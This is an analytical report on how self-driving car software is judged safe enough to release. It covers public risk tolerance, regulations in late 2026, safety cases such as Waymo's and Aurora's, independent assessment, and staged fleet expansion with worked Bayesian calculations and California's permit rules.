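In a 2018 study that Koopman and Widen cite, Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people to estimate how safe self-driving cars must be for the public to accept them. Some respondents judged the risks of human-driven cars and others those of self-driving cars, at various stated frequencies of harm. The researchers then compared the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable, and had to reduce the current risk about a hundredfold to be broadly acceptable.

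The hypothetical software is 1.7 times as safe as human drivers, so it would meet neither standard. Real companies would struggle to prove that they had met either one. At the American death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculations, a fleet would have to drive 1.1 to 1.4 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was four to five times as safe as human drivers, and 27.5 billion to show that it was a hundred times as safe.

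These figures are too uncertain to write into a rule. They come from one survey about hypothetical risks, and few people can picture the difference between one death in 100 million miles and one in 10 billion. What people do may also differ from what they tell a researcher. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, in which most respondents were afraid of self-driving technology, yet Waymo's driverless taxis attract many passengers. Those passengers' choice to ride doesn't show that the cyclists and pedestrians around them accept the risk.

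### What the law requires in late 2026

#### The UN and the European Union

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared the main legal texts in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*. UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, for Level 4, both treat risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

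Both definitions refer to the overall risk to vehicle occupants and other road users, so a manufacturer could argue that improved passenger safety offsets the harm to cyclists. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear how an authority should treat anything beyond net accident statistics. But both regulations require cars to obey traffic rules, so running red lights would count separately against the hypothetical software.

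Germany's permit rules for driverless vehicles are inconsistent. One provision bars the vehicles from endangering life and limb at all, which no vehicle can guarantee. Another allows risk up to the level typical of local traffic, and a third calls for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The hypothetical software would fail the first provision but could meet the other two.

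On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to provide structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of how they manage safety, and monitor their vehicles in service. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States among the markets that endorsed the regulation. Because it is a global technical regulation, it binds manufacturers only where a government has also adopted it into its own rules.

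#### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act is the clearest of the texts that Nolte and colleagues reviewed. A car must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, and the government must write safety principles that secure the careful and competent standard. The principles were still in draft in September 2026. ITS UK, an industry association that supports the draft, writes in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) that they cover traffic rules, hazards, predictable behaviour and the protection of vulnerable road users. A British regulator would therefore have grounds to object to the invented software's record with cyclists even if its total were good enough.

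Local bodies may consider more than crash risk. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including congestion, accessibility and how the cars interact with emergency services.

#### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars. As Koopman and Widen explain, no federal agency approves a vehicle before its release, and the federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, not how well software drives. A company could therefore deploy the invented software without showing a federal regulator that the software saves any lives, although it might need a state permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act after release if it finds a safety defect. Red-light running would probably count as one, since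 Tesla has had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs. A rise in cyclist deaths would be harder to act on unless investigators could trace it to a particular fault.

A company that wants to leave out required equipment, such as manual controls, can ask for an exemption. According to a Federal Register notice, one possible ground is that the vehicle's overall safety is "at least equal" to that of vehicles without an exemption. Like the similar French railway rule, this standard allows better performance in one respect to make up for worse performance in another. NHTSA is also removing some of the equipment requirements. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

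NHTSA also plans its first standards for how the software drives. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described them in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) as a set of "behavioral competencies" with objective tests, which the agency wants to complete before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in September that NHTSA was still preparing the first notice, which comes before any proposed rule.

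Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Objective tests can provide that certainty, and they would detect a car that fails to stop for school buses. But a system could pass them all and still kill more cyclists than human drivers do. Unless NHTSA also limits the harm vehicles may cause in service, American law will still have no general standard for an acceptable number of deaths.

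## Making the release decision

In the United States, the people who approve a driverless release have no legal limit on deaths to apply and too few miles of driving data to estimate the death rate. They can instead judge an argument that combines simulation, track and road tests, engineering analysis and the record of earlier versions. Developers usually set out this argument in a safety case.

### From claim to evidence

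A safety case starts with the broad claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers split that claim into narrower ones until they can support each with something a reviewer can check, such as a test result or an audit. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo does this. It notes that other industries often developed such arguments only after a disaster, and cites the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Columbia space shuttle.

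Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, has published the upper levels of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five sub-claims support it: the vehicle drives safely when everything works, it stays safe when something fails, it copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company corrects the safety problems it finds, and the company is trustworthy. A lower-level claim is that Aurora monitors safety by measuring safety performance indicators.

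Waymo's collision avoidance tests serve as a short worked example. They test the software in conflicts started by another road user, such as a car pulling out, and compare it with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The branch below is abridged, and its evidence is filled in for illustration.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In conflicts that others start, the car avoids collisions at least as well as the model driver |
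| Sub-claim 1 | This is a reasonable thing to require |
| Evidence for 1 | Research on how attentive drivers respond; reasons for rejecting other comparisons |
| Sub-claim 2 | The tests credibly show that the car meets the requirement |
| Evidence for 2 | Scores for each group of scenarios; checks on the simulator; a comparison of the scenarios with local roads |
| Limits | Excludes conflicts that the car starts and driving with failed components; weaker for the most severe crashes |

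The car could pass because the model driver reacts too slowly, which would make sub-claim 1 false, or because the scenarios are too easy, which would make sub-claim 2 false. The scoring can also hide failures. Waymo counts the scenarios in which the car does better or worse than the model driver, then grades the group of scenarios as a whole. Suppose that in 200 scenarios with cyclists, the car avoids 12 collisions that the model driver has, but has 5 that the model driver avoids. The group would get a good score, but someone would still need to find out whether those 5 collisions have a common cause.

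People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to collect evidence that favours it. Waymo's template therefore has a column for the limits of each argument and another for the alternatives its staff rejected. Favarò and colleagues also concede that a well-made argument does not mean the driving system is good. Legal risk may make candour harder, because *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) predicts that courts will scrutinise these arguments in liability cases, where a frank list of weaknesses could help the other side.

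### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the topics a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the product's whole life cycle. The developer must produce certain documents, such as a hazard log, but can choose its own design process. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

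UL 4600 does not set a pass mark, define an acceptable level of risk or give rules for making an ethical release decision. An assessor who thinks a company's target is too lax therefore cannot cite a number from the standard to challenge it.

The standard does require an independent assessor, but Koopman, one of its main contributors, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the assessor may come from inside the company. The assessor mostly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The company does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside. Conformance is therefore good evidence that a company has covered the necessary topics, but much weaker evidence that its answers are right.

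### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published the most detail about how it uses evidence to make release decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, May 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews these criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

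| Group | Waymo's criteria | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering hazards | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have found and reduced the risks from faults, design gaps, misuse and attacks, and whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Predicted collisions | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk | How the car compares with the model driver in conflicts, and with human crash rates at each level of severity |
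| Conduct toward other road users | Impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users | How often the car stops or gets stranded where it shouldn't, whether it obeys traffic law, and how it behaves near people on foot, bicycles, scooters and motorcycles |
| Severe cases | High severity assessment | How the car performs in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
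| Open issues | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and whether known risks are under control |
| Field monitoring | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new hazards in service and suspend operation if necessary |

The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulations of how near-collisions could have ended. Reviewers compare it with the human benchmark, and with the rates for earlier releases to see whether an update has made the driving worse. Some of the data come from earlier releases, so the prediction also depends on Waymo's judgement of which older data still apply to the new release.

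Tracking how often new severe situations turn up is a sensible way to deal with rare hazards, because testers can use it to estimate how many encounters with unfamiliar ones lie ahead. But getting a low estimate takes a lot of driving. If testers find no new kind of severe situation in 10 million miles, then by the zero-event rule the fleet could still be meeting one every 3.3 million miles. At that rate, a service that drives 50 million miles a quarter would meet about 15 in its first quarter.

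Several of the criteria measure whether staff have done the work, not how well the car drives. Under risk management, any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an escalated issue, which needs review, approval and a deadline. As written, this rule seems to allow a release with known issues open, provided someone has accepted each one and the fixes are on schedule. That can be reasonable for a minor fault, but it means much depends on the judgment of the person who accepts the risk.

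#### Who proposes, reviews and approves

Each of Waymo's evaluation methods has an owner, who recommends its targets and writes a report on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it. When it approves a release, it can restrict the mileage and the pace of the rollout.

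Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation begins, with the Safety Board's approval. This helps because a team that has already seen the results, with a launch date approaching, can easily persuade itself that a score just below the target is good enough. The protection is only partial, because staff usually have some idea of how the software will perform when they propose the targets, and the same board approves both the targets and the release.

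#### What Waymo leaves out

None of the targets appear in the paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Without the targets, readers can tell what Waymo examines but not how well a release must perform.

No criterion formally takes priority over the others. A single event has blocked a release in the past, but according to Favarò and colleagues, one failing indicator is seldom enough to make the risk unreasonable. The overall judgement is qualitative, because they don't think anyone can yet combine risks from so many sources into one number.

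They are probably right, because there is no sensible way to add the chance of a cyberattack to a count of overdue bug fixes. But a qualitative judgement leaves outsiders with little to check. Suppose a release cuts predicted collisions by 10% but misses its target for obeying traffic rules. Koopman's minimum conditions would rule it out, whereas Waymo might approve it. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that a missed target delays approval and prompts engineers to investigate, but neither paper explains what would end the delay. Waymo could answer much of this criticism by publishing, for each release, which targets it missed and why the board approved it anyway.

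### How other developers decide

Aurora adapts its safety case to each kind of operation. Driving on public roads with an operator at the wheel required about 200 claims, and driving without one required almost 500 (Aurora, 2022). The difference roughly indicates how much more a company has to establish before it can remove the operator.

Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which gathers evidence, and staff then assess whether the evidence is sufficient. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can approve, restrict or postpone the operation. This process is more like a checklist than Waymo's because each claim is assessed separately. Aurora has published more of its argument's structure, while Waymo has been more specific about what its tests compare. Neither company has published the thresholds and evidence an outsider would need to repeat its decision.

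PlusAI, another truck developer, reports progress on its safety case as a percentage. In August 2026, Walford reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the company's "Safety Case Readiness" was 93.4%. If that is the share of claims completed, a case with 500 claims would have 33 left. The figure may help managers plan, but it is a very weak measure of risk, because teams tend to finish easy claims first and a single missing claim about detecting pedestrians could matter more than all the others.

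Release decisions also depend heavily on less formal methods. Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners in 2026, who described a mixture of requirements, performance scores, scenario coverage, mileage and certification results. One evaluates results against requirements written before the tests begin. Two rely partly on experience when they can't tell whether testing has been sufficient. Two others said that time and resources influence how much testing they do, so a team may sometimes stop because it has run out of time.

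Two of the practitioners look for the point where they have enough driving data and the car keeps behaving as expected. This approach helps catch common faults but gives poor evidence about rare ones. One of the two practitioners said it is hard to know how much road testing is enough.

The same practitioner's company uses structured safety arguments, but these haven't settled what counts as "safe enough". None of the nine interviewees reported a generally effective way to set that top-level criterion or to argue for the safety of learned software. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts and relied on what the interviewees told them, so the study can't show how common these practices are. Most were engineers, testers or researchers, so their accounts are probably more informative about how staff prepare a release than about how executives approve one.

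### Launching with less than full confidence

Positive trust balance makes this uncertainty explicit. In exchange for letting a company launch with lower confidence in its safety, Koopman and Wagner require four things:

- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable
- rigorous engineering, including established safety standards for the conventional parts of the software
- monitoring in service that detects and corrects problems before they cause serious harm
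- a safety culture strong enough to keep the company to these commitments

An example shows why the monitoring matters. Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that the software halves the human injury rate and a 20% chance that it doubles it. The expected result is a 20% drop in injuries. At the injury rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 8 reported injuries in 10 million miles, good software about 4, and bad software about 15. After 10 million miles, the company could usually tell which it had, and bad software would have caused about 8 more injuries than human drivers. If the company drove 500 million miles before checking the data, bad software would cause about 385 more.

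The company should act even before the 15 injuries occur. Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to every incident, including near misses, instead of following the traditional approach to recalls, in which a manufacturer acts only after crashes show a clear trend. They also want developers to tie the indicators they monitor to claims in the safety case. For example, if a developer claims that the car reliably detects pedestrians outside crosswalks, it should re-examine that claim after a run of late detections, before anyone is hurt.

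#### How companies could abuse it

A company could use positive trust balance to justify launching unfinished software. Koopman and Wagner warn against setting low standards at the start on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. They also warn against using the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect established practice in the rest of the system. Engineers have no settled method for proving that a neural network detects every pedestrian, but they have long known how to design reliable brakes and test ordinary code.

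The requirement to do as much testing as is "practicable" is another weak point. If "practicable" means what a particular company can afford, the developers with the least money get the lowest threshold, even though their cars put the public in the same danger.

Monitoring and safety culture are also largely promises, and keeping them gets more expensive once a service has customers. Uber had a camera on every safety driver before the Tempe crash but seldom reviewed the video. A company could make its promise easier to check by writing down, before launch, which indicators it will monitor, what values would lead it to stop the service and who has the authority to stop it. If it can't specify these, its promise does little to justify accepting the lower confidence.

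### The company as its own judge

All these methods leave most of the judgement to a company that gains from launching. In *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022), Koopman asks the reader to imagine running a start-up whose investors will withdraw unless it demonstrates a driverless car by 31 December. It is early December, and the company has no safety case. In this scenario, the reader estimates a five-in-six chance that nobody gets hurt and hopes to make $1 billion when the company goes public.

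By those figures, going ahead is worth roughly $830 million to the reader on average, even if any injury would put the company out of business. A possible settlement of a few million dollars adds an expected cost of less than $1 million. The physical risk to the pedestrian hardly affects the calculation. The demonstration will also probably go well, and everyone involved can then cite the result as proof that the decision was safe.

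The example shows how strong the incentive can be, but not how often executives give in to it. It also fits a start-up better than an established operator. Waymo could lose its permits and existing business after a reckless release, so it has commercial reasons for caution as well as haste. Still, a company growing as fast as Waymo plans to will have many smaller deadlines, and a board under pressure can relax a qualitative standard without outsiders noticing.

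It makes sense for the company to keep a large role because its engineers know the system best, and it has to decide on software updates far more often than an outside body could review them. But someone else can still check its work.

#### Independent assessment

An outside assessor can find errors that the development team has stopped noticing. Torc, a truck developer, accepts that "industry self-assessment isn't enough". An assessment's value depends on what the assessor examined and who paid for it.

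Gatik, which develops driverless trucks for short freight routes, hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to review its work. In April 2025, *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* (Automated Warehouse) reported that Gatik had received "independent validation". Gatik then replaced its announcement with a corrected version (Gatik, 2025), which describes the review as a "preliminary assessment" of the company's approach and a "progress checkpoint". TÜV SÜD had found that Gatik's approach met its requirements. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the trucks were safe enough to release.

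Gatik kept the development of its safety case separate from the assessment. According to Gatik's *Setting a New Standard for Safe, Scalable Driverless Operations*, it developed its safety case framework with Edge Case Research, a different firm from its assessor. It is less clear whether Torc separated the two, because FreightWaves reports in *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case* that Edge Case would both help with Torc's safety case and conduct independent assessments. A firm that helps to write a safety case will find it harder to reject. The pool of experts also appears small, because Edge Case worked with UL on UL 4600, and Koopman and Wagner listed it as their affiliation when they proposed positive trust balance.

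Even an assessor who had no part in the design depends on the client for future contracts. A report would be more convincing if it stated whether the assessor saw the raw evidence, repeated any of the tests and could publish objections without the client's permission.

#### Approval by a regulator

A regulator can refuse permission and has no financial stake in the company. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* notes that international rules already require a safety argument before a type of automated vehicle can be approved. California requires a safety case too. In Britain, the draft safety principles that ITS UK supports will guide the original authorisation, monitoring and later assessment.

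Requiring a regulator's approval is the strongest remedy for commercial pressure, but regulators depend on the company for nearly all their evidence, and few have the staff to question 500 technical claims. They are also biased toward delay, because the public will blame an official who approves a car that kills someone but is unlikely to blame one whose delay allows deaths that better software would have prevented.

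Waymo has preferred a lighter form of oversight. In comments to the US Department of Transportation in 2021, it proposed that manufacturers begin by certifying their own safety cases. Favarò and colleagues describe this as the first step in a phased approach. A formal certificate would make it harder for a company to disown its claims after a crash, but nobody outside the company would have to agree with those claims before launch.

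#### Separate safety boards

A board inside the company can review every important release and see evidence that the company would not publish. Waymo also has a safety case team that is separate from the people who run its tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These arrangements help catch honest mistakes but do less to counter commercial pressure, because everyone involved works for Waymo. Aurora's board likewise consists of company leaders. Outside members with a veto and no financial interest in the launch would make such a board much more independent.

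The three remedies work best on different decisions. A regulator could approve the targets before a first driverless launch or a major change, and an outside assessor could check samples of the evidence against them. The company's board could then handle routine updates, provided it reported every missed target to the regulator. The company would still make most decisions, but it could no longer quietly relax a target as a deadline approached.

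## Expanding in stages

A company can start by putting newly approved software in a few cars in a few cities and expand only as evidence accumulates, so that a mistaken approval exposes few people to risk. Developers and regulators already work roughly this way. It is harder to decide how much further operation a clean record justifies.

### Limits on exposure

Favarò and colleagues describe four limits that Waymo's Safety Board can place on the use of a release when approving it: which operating conditions to include, how fast the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles among cities. They give no figures for these limits.

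Restricting the operating conditions can lower the rate and severity of crashes as well as exposure. If the software is unproven in dense fog, the board can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, but the company then collects no driverless data in fog and has to rely on safety drivers and simulation until it is ready to add fog to the domain.

A slow rollout gives staff time to react. Suppose an update causes one extra injury per 500,000 miles, and staff need three days after the first injury to trace the fault and restore the old version. Waymo's fleet drove about 560,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026. In those three days, the update would be expected to injure about 3.4 more people if every car had it, and 0.17 if 5% of the cars did. But if only injuries reveal the fault, a slow rollout does not change the expected number of miles driven with the update before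 the first injury.

A cap on mileage limits exposure more directly than a cap on the number of cars, because a company could double its exposure by running the same cars for twice as many hours.

How a company divides its miles among cities matters because the same software may be better proven in one place than another. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different rainfall. Suppose a company may drive 10 million miles. It knows its cars injure someone once per 2 million miles in City A. In rainier City B, it thinks there is an 80% chance of the same rate and a 20% chance of one injury per 250,000 miles. If it splits the miles equally, it should expect 8.5 injuries. If it drives only a million of them in City B, it should expect 5.7, and that million would usually be enough to tell which rate is right.

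### Why the first stage should be small

Before launch, the main risk may be that the safety case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put a worst-case figure on the chance of an accident the next time a system is used:

worst-case risk = p × claimed risk + (1 − p) × risk if the claim is wrong

If engineers claim a risk of one in a billion per trip and are 99% confident in that claim, there is still a 1% chance that they are wrong and the risk is as high as one in 1,000. Allowing for that doubt, the overall risk could be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Strengthening the claim to one in 10 billion would barely change this overall risk, but raising confidence in the claim to 99.5% would roughly halve it.

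Accident-free operation lowers the worst-case figure because it makes the most dangerous possibilities implausible. In another of the paper's examples, engineers are 80% confident that the risk is at most one in 100,000. After 1,000 accident-free trips, the worst-case risk is about one in 10,000. The risk is therefore most uncertain during the early trips, which also reduce that uncertainty the most. This is a good reason to make them with few cars.

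### Confidence in the next stage

In 2022, Bishop and colleagues proposed a way to decide how large the next stage can be. They calculate the chance of getting through a limited period without a mishap. The analyst has to define a mishap beforehand, for example as an injury crash that the software caused.

The calculation starts with P, the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. A system without one never has a mishap. If the system does have a fault, nobody knows how often it causes mishaps, so let x be the chance that such a system would have got through its past operation without one. If the next stage is k times as long as the past operation, the chance that the faulty system gets through both periods is x^(k+1). Given the clean record so far, the chance of no mishap in the next stage is:

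(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Since x is unknown, the analyst uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result. This is another form of conservative Bayesian inference.

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the lowest result is about 0.94, when x is about 0.69. A fault with this x had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has only a 16% chance of staying hidden throughout the next stage. Other values of x give a higher result because a fault that caused mishaps more often would probably have shown up already, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause a mishap in the next stage.

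| Length of next stage, as a multiple of past operation (k) | Worst-case chance of no mishap, P = 0.8 | Worst-case chance of no mishap, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 97% |
| 3 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 85% | 93% |
| 100 | 81% | 91% |

A short record can justify a modest expansion. But when the next stage is 100 times as long as the past operation, the result is barely above the prior, so the company is relying almost entirely on what it believed before launch.

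#### A test fleet of 1, 3 and 9 vehicles

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a company that is 80% confident in its test cars and wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each stage. For these values, the table gives k = 3, so each stage can be up to three times as long as all previous operation combined.

| Month | Vehicles | Vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
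| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company then stops adding vehicles, its nine vehicles will use up the 39 vehicle-months in about 4.3 months. But their driving also adds to the record, so after one more month without a mishap, the total is 22 vehicle-months, which supports another 66.

The calculation does not justify the first month, because there is no past operation to count. The worst-case chance of no mishap in that month is the prior, 80%, which is below the company's requirement, so the company needs another protection at the start, such as a safety driver.

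Staging also can't make a faulty system safe. If the 80% prior is right, a mishap has up to a 20% chance of eventually happening, however slowly the fleet grows. But with staging, a mishap is more likely to come while the fleet is small enough to stop before the fault does much more harm.

#### How growth shortens the period covered

The method limits the amount of operation, and a growing fleet uses up that amount faster. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year without a mishap is covered for another five years. If the company instead adds cars at a steady rate, starting from none, total operation grows with the square of time. Multiplying total operation by k + 1 then multiplies the elapsed time by only √(k + 1), so the further period covered is:

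(√(k + 1) − 1) × time so far

For k = 5, this is about 1.45 years after the first year. The result does not depend on how many cars the company adds each month, as long as it adds the same number every month.

If the fleet keeps doubling at a steady rate, the period covered stops lengthening. A fleet that has long doubled every six months takes about 2.6 doublings, or 15 to 16 months, to drive another five times the distance it has already driven, however many years it has been running. Waymo plans to grow at roughly that pace, quintupling its fleet by the end of 2027.

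If a fleet grows suddenly, even a long operating record may cover only a short period ahead. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run in a restricted environment for two years. That record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles enter service every month. Adding three a month for the first year, then ten a month, keeps the period covered above 15 months.

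### When the method fails

The calculation assumes that the system's chance of a mishap stays the same. After a software update, the company can't rely on that assumption unless it can show that the new version is no more dangerous.

Changing the operating conditions causes the same problem. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter performance. They also point out that one test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a later fleet will run.

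The prior is the hardest input to justify. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a simple safety system has no dangerous fault in a setting such as a truck in a mine, but they do not expect this for cars on public roads. In their test-fleet example, they instead assume 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, 100 vehicle-months of 10,000 km each carry about a 1% chance of an accident, which is small enough to ignore beside the 10% risk the company accepts. The chance is too large to ignore over longer distances. Even at the target rate, it is about 10% within 10 million km and 50% within 70 million.

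A prior that is too high can be badly misleading. If the evidence supports only 50% confidence instead of 80%, the chance of no mishap for k = 3 could be as low as 70%. Engineers have been this wrong about expensive, carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

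A single mishap also removes all the confidence this version of the method provides, because a system without a dangerous fault could not have had a mishap. This is reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident per 100 million km and has one in its first 100,000 km, something is probably wrong. But the rule is unworkable for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

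### California's permit ladder

California sets minimum test mileages for each step from testing with a safety driver to full deployment, and for major changes afterwards. The figures below come from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, on testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, on deployment.

| Step | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
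| Before driverless deployment | 50,000 driverless miles | 500,000 driverless miles |
| Before a major change to a deployment permit | 25,000 test miles | 250,000 test miles |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each step. Truck developers can do much of their testing in other states if they submit the reports California requires. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in the state, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

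A company with a deployment permit must apply to amend it before entering a new area, using a new type of road or raising its maximum speed by more than 15 mph. It must also apply before introducing a new vehicle model, changing its operating hours or removing a weather restriction. It must submit its test miles and an updated safety case. These are sensible points for a review because each change makes the company's earlier record less relevant.

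The list of changes leaves out fleet size and software updates. A company can therefore grow from 100 cars to 10,000 under the same permit, although the DMV can cut the fleet later if it finds a problem. The required testing offers little support for such growth. If a company completes 50,000 driverless miles without a mishap and uses k = 5, its record supports another 250,000 miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would drive that distance in 18 days.

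The 25,000 miles for a new area or road type are even weaker statistical evidence. By the zero-event rule, driving that far without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below one per 8,300 miles.

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, no state other than California requires a set number of test miles. Sidley also notes that a bill before Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting driverless systems whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. If passed, it could remove many of California's staged requirements.

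The DMV can also move a company back to an earlier stage. It can restrict where and when the fleet runs, or require a person in each car again. A restriction lasts until the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. This power is the best feature of the rules, because it lets the DMV respond to evidence that emerges only after a company has driven more than the minimum mileage.

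### How Waymo enters a new city or road type

The Public Utilities Commission, which approves passenger service in California, admitted Waymo to its pilot programme with a driver in July 2019 and approved its driverless deployment in August 2023, with two other approvals in between. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger deployment area that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). Nine months after the DMV's approval, Waymo received permission to expand.

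The permit sets only the outer limits. In the letter, Waymo lists every type of road, all speed limits, all hours and all rain and fog, and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. Within those limits, Waymo makes most of the choices that matter most for exposure. It chooses where and when its cars run, and it can restrict them at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather.

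Waymo says its staff study local driving and update the software before its cars drive in a new area. The company then validates the system, begins driverless operation and expands in increments while monitoring performance. The letter gives no minimum mileage or pass mark for these steps, so nobody outside Waymo can tell from it how much local evidence a launch requires.

A new road type can require preparation beyond the driving software. Waymo separately reviews whether its operations and incident teams are ready for some expansions, and Favarò and colleagues give freeways as an example. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit at 65 mph instead of just blocking traffic, as it would on a city street. Even so, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

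The DMV's November 2025 approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, in both existing and new areas. Waymo can introduce the vehicle and enter a new city at different times, and would learn more by doing so. If a new vehicle has trouble in a new city, engineers have to work out which change caused it.

### A sample stage plan

The following plan is for a company bringing a driverless taxi service to one new city, in dry weather and on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph throughout. A mishap is an injury crash caused by the software. The company's evidence supports 80% confidence that its cars cause such crashes so rarely that none is likely during the plan. It can therefore use k = 3, which sets each mileage cap at three times the total driven so far.

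| Stage | Entry conditions | Maximum cars | Mileage cap for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety driver in the car | The safety case covers this city; simulation and closed-course tests meet targets set in advance | 7 | 50,000 |
| 2. Driverless, with employees as passengers | No mishap in stage 1, counting those the safety driver prevented; staff answer emergency services within 30 seconds | 20 | 150,000 |
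| 3. Driverless, with invited passengers | No mishap in stage 2; hard braking and stranded cars no more common than predicted | 80 | 600,000 |
| 4. Open to the public | The same conditions for stage 3; an outside assessor has checked a sample of the records | 320 | 2.4 million |

If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, every stage takes about eight weeks. The limit on cars keeps the company from reaching a mileage cap in a few days, before staff have time to examine the data. In stage 1, engineers simulate each takeover to judge whether the software would have caused a mishap if no one had taken over.

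The company also writes down its stopping rules before stage 1 and gives the authority to apply them to someone who doesn't answer to the launch team:

- If the software causes an injury crash, or staff can't rule that out within a day, all driverless operation in the city stops. The company returns to stage 1 with a revised safety case and a newly justified prior.
- If a car runs a red light, fails to yield to a pedestrian or enters a closed road, the company stops driving in the conditions where it happened. It resumes one stage lower after engineers have found and fixed the cause.
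- If hard braking, late detections of pedestrians or stranded cars are twice as common as predicted, the fleet stops growing until staff can explain why.
- A software update goes to 5% of the cars for a week first. If the company can't show that the new version is at least as safe, the mileage count returns to zero.

To add rain or freeways, the company repeats the plan and counts only miles driven in the new conditions. This is slow, and a company with long experience driving in rain in similar cities could reasonably argue for a larger first stage. It should have to make that argument in the safety case, with data from those cities.

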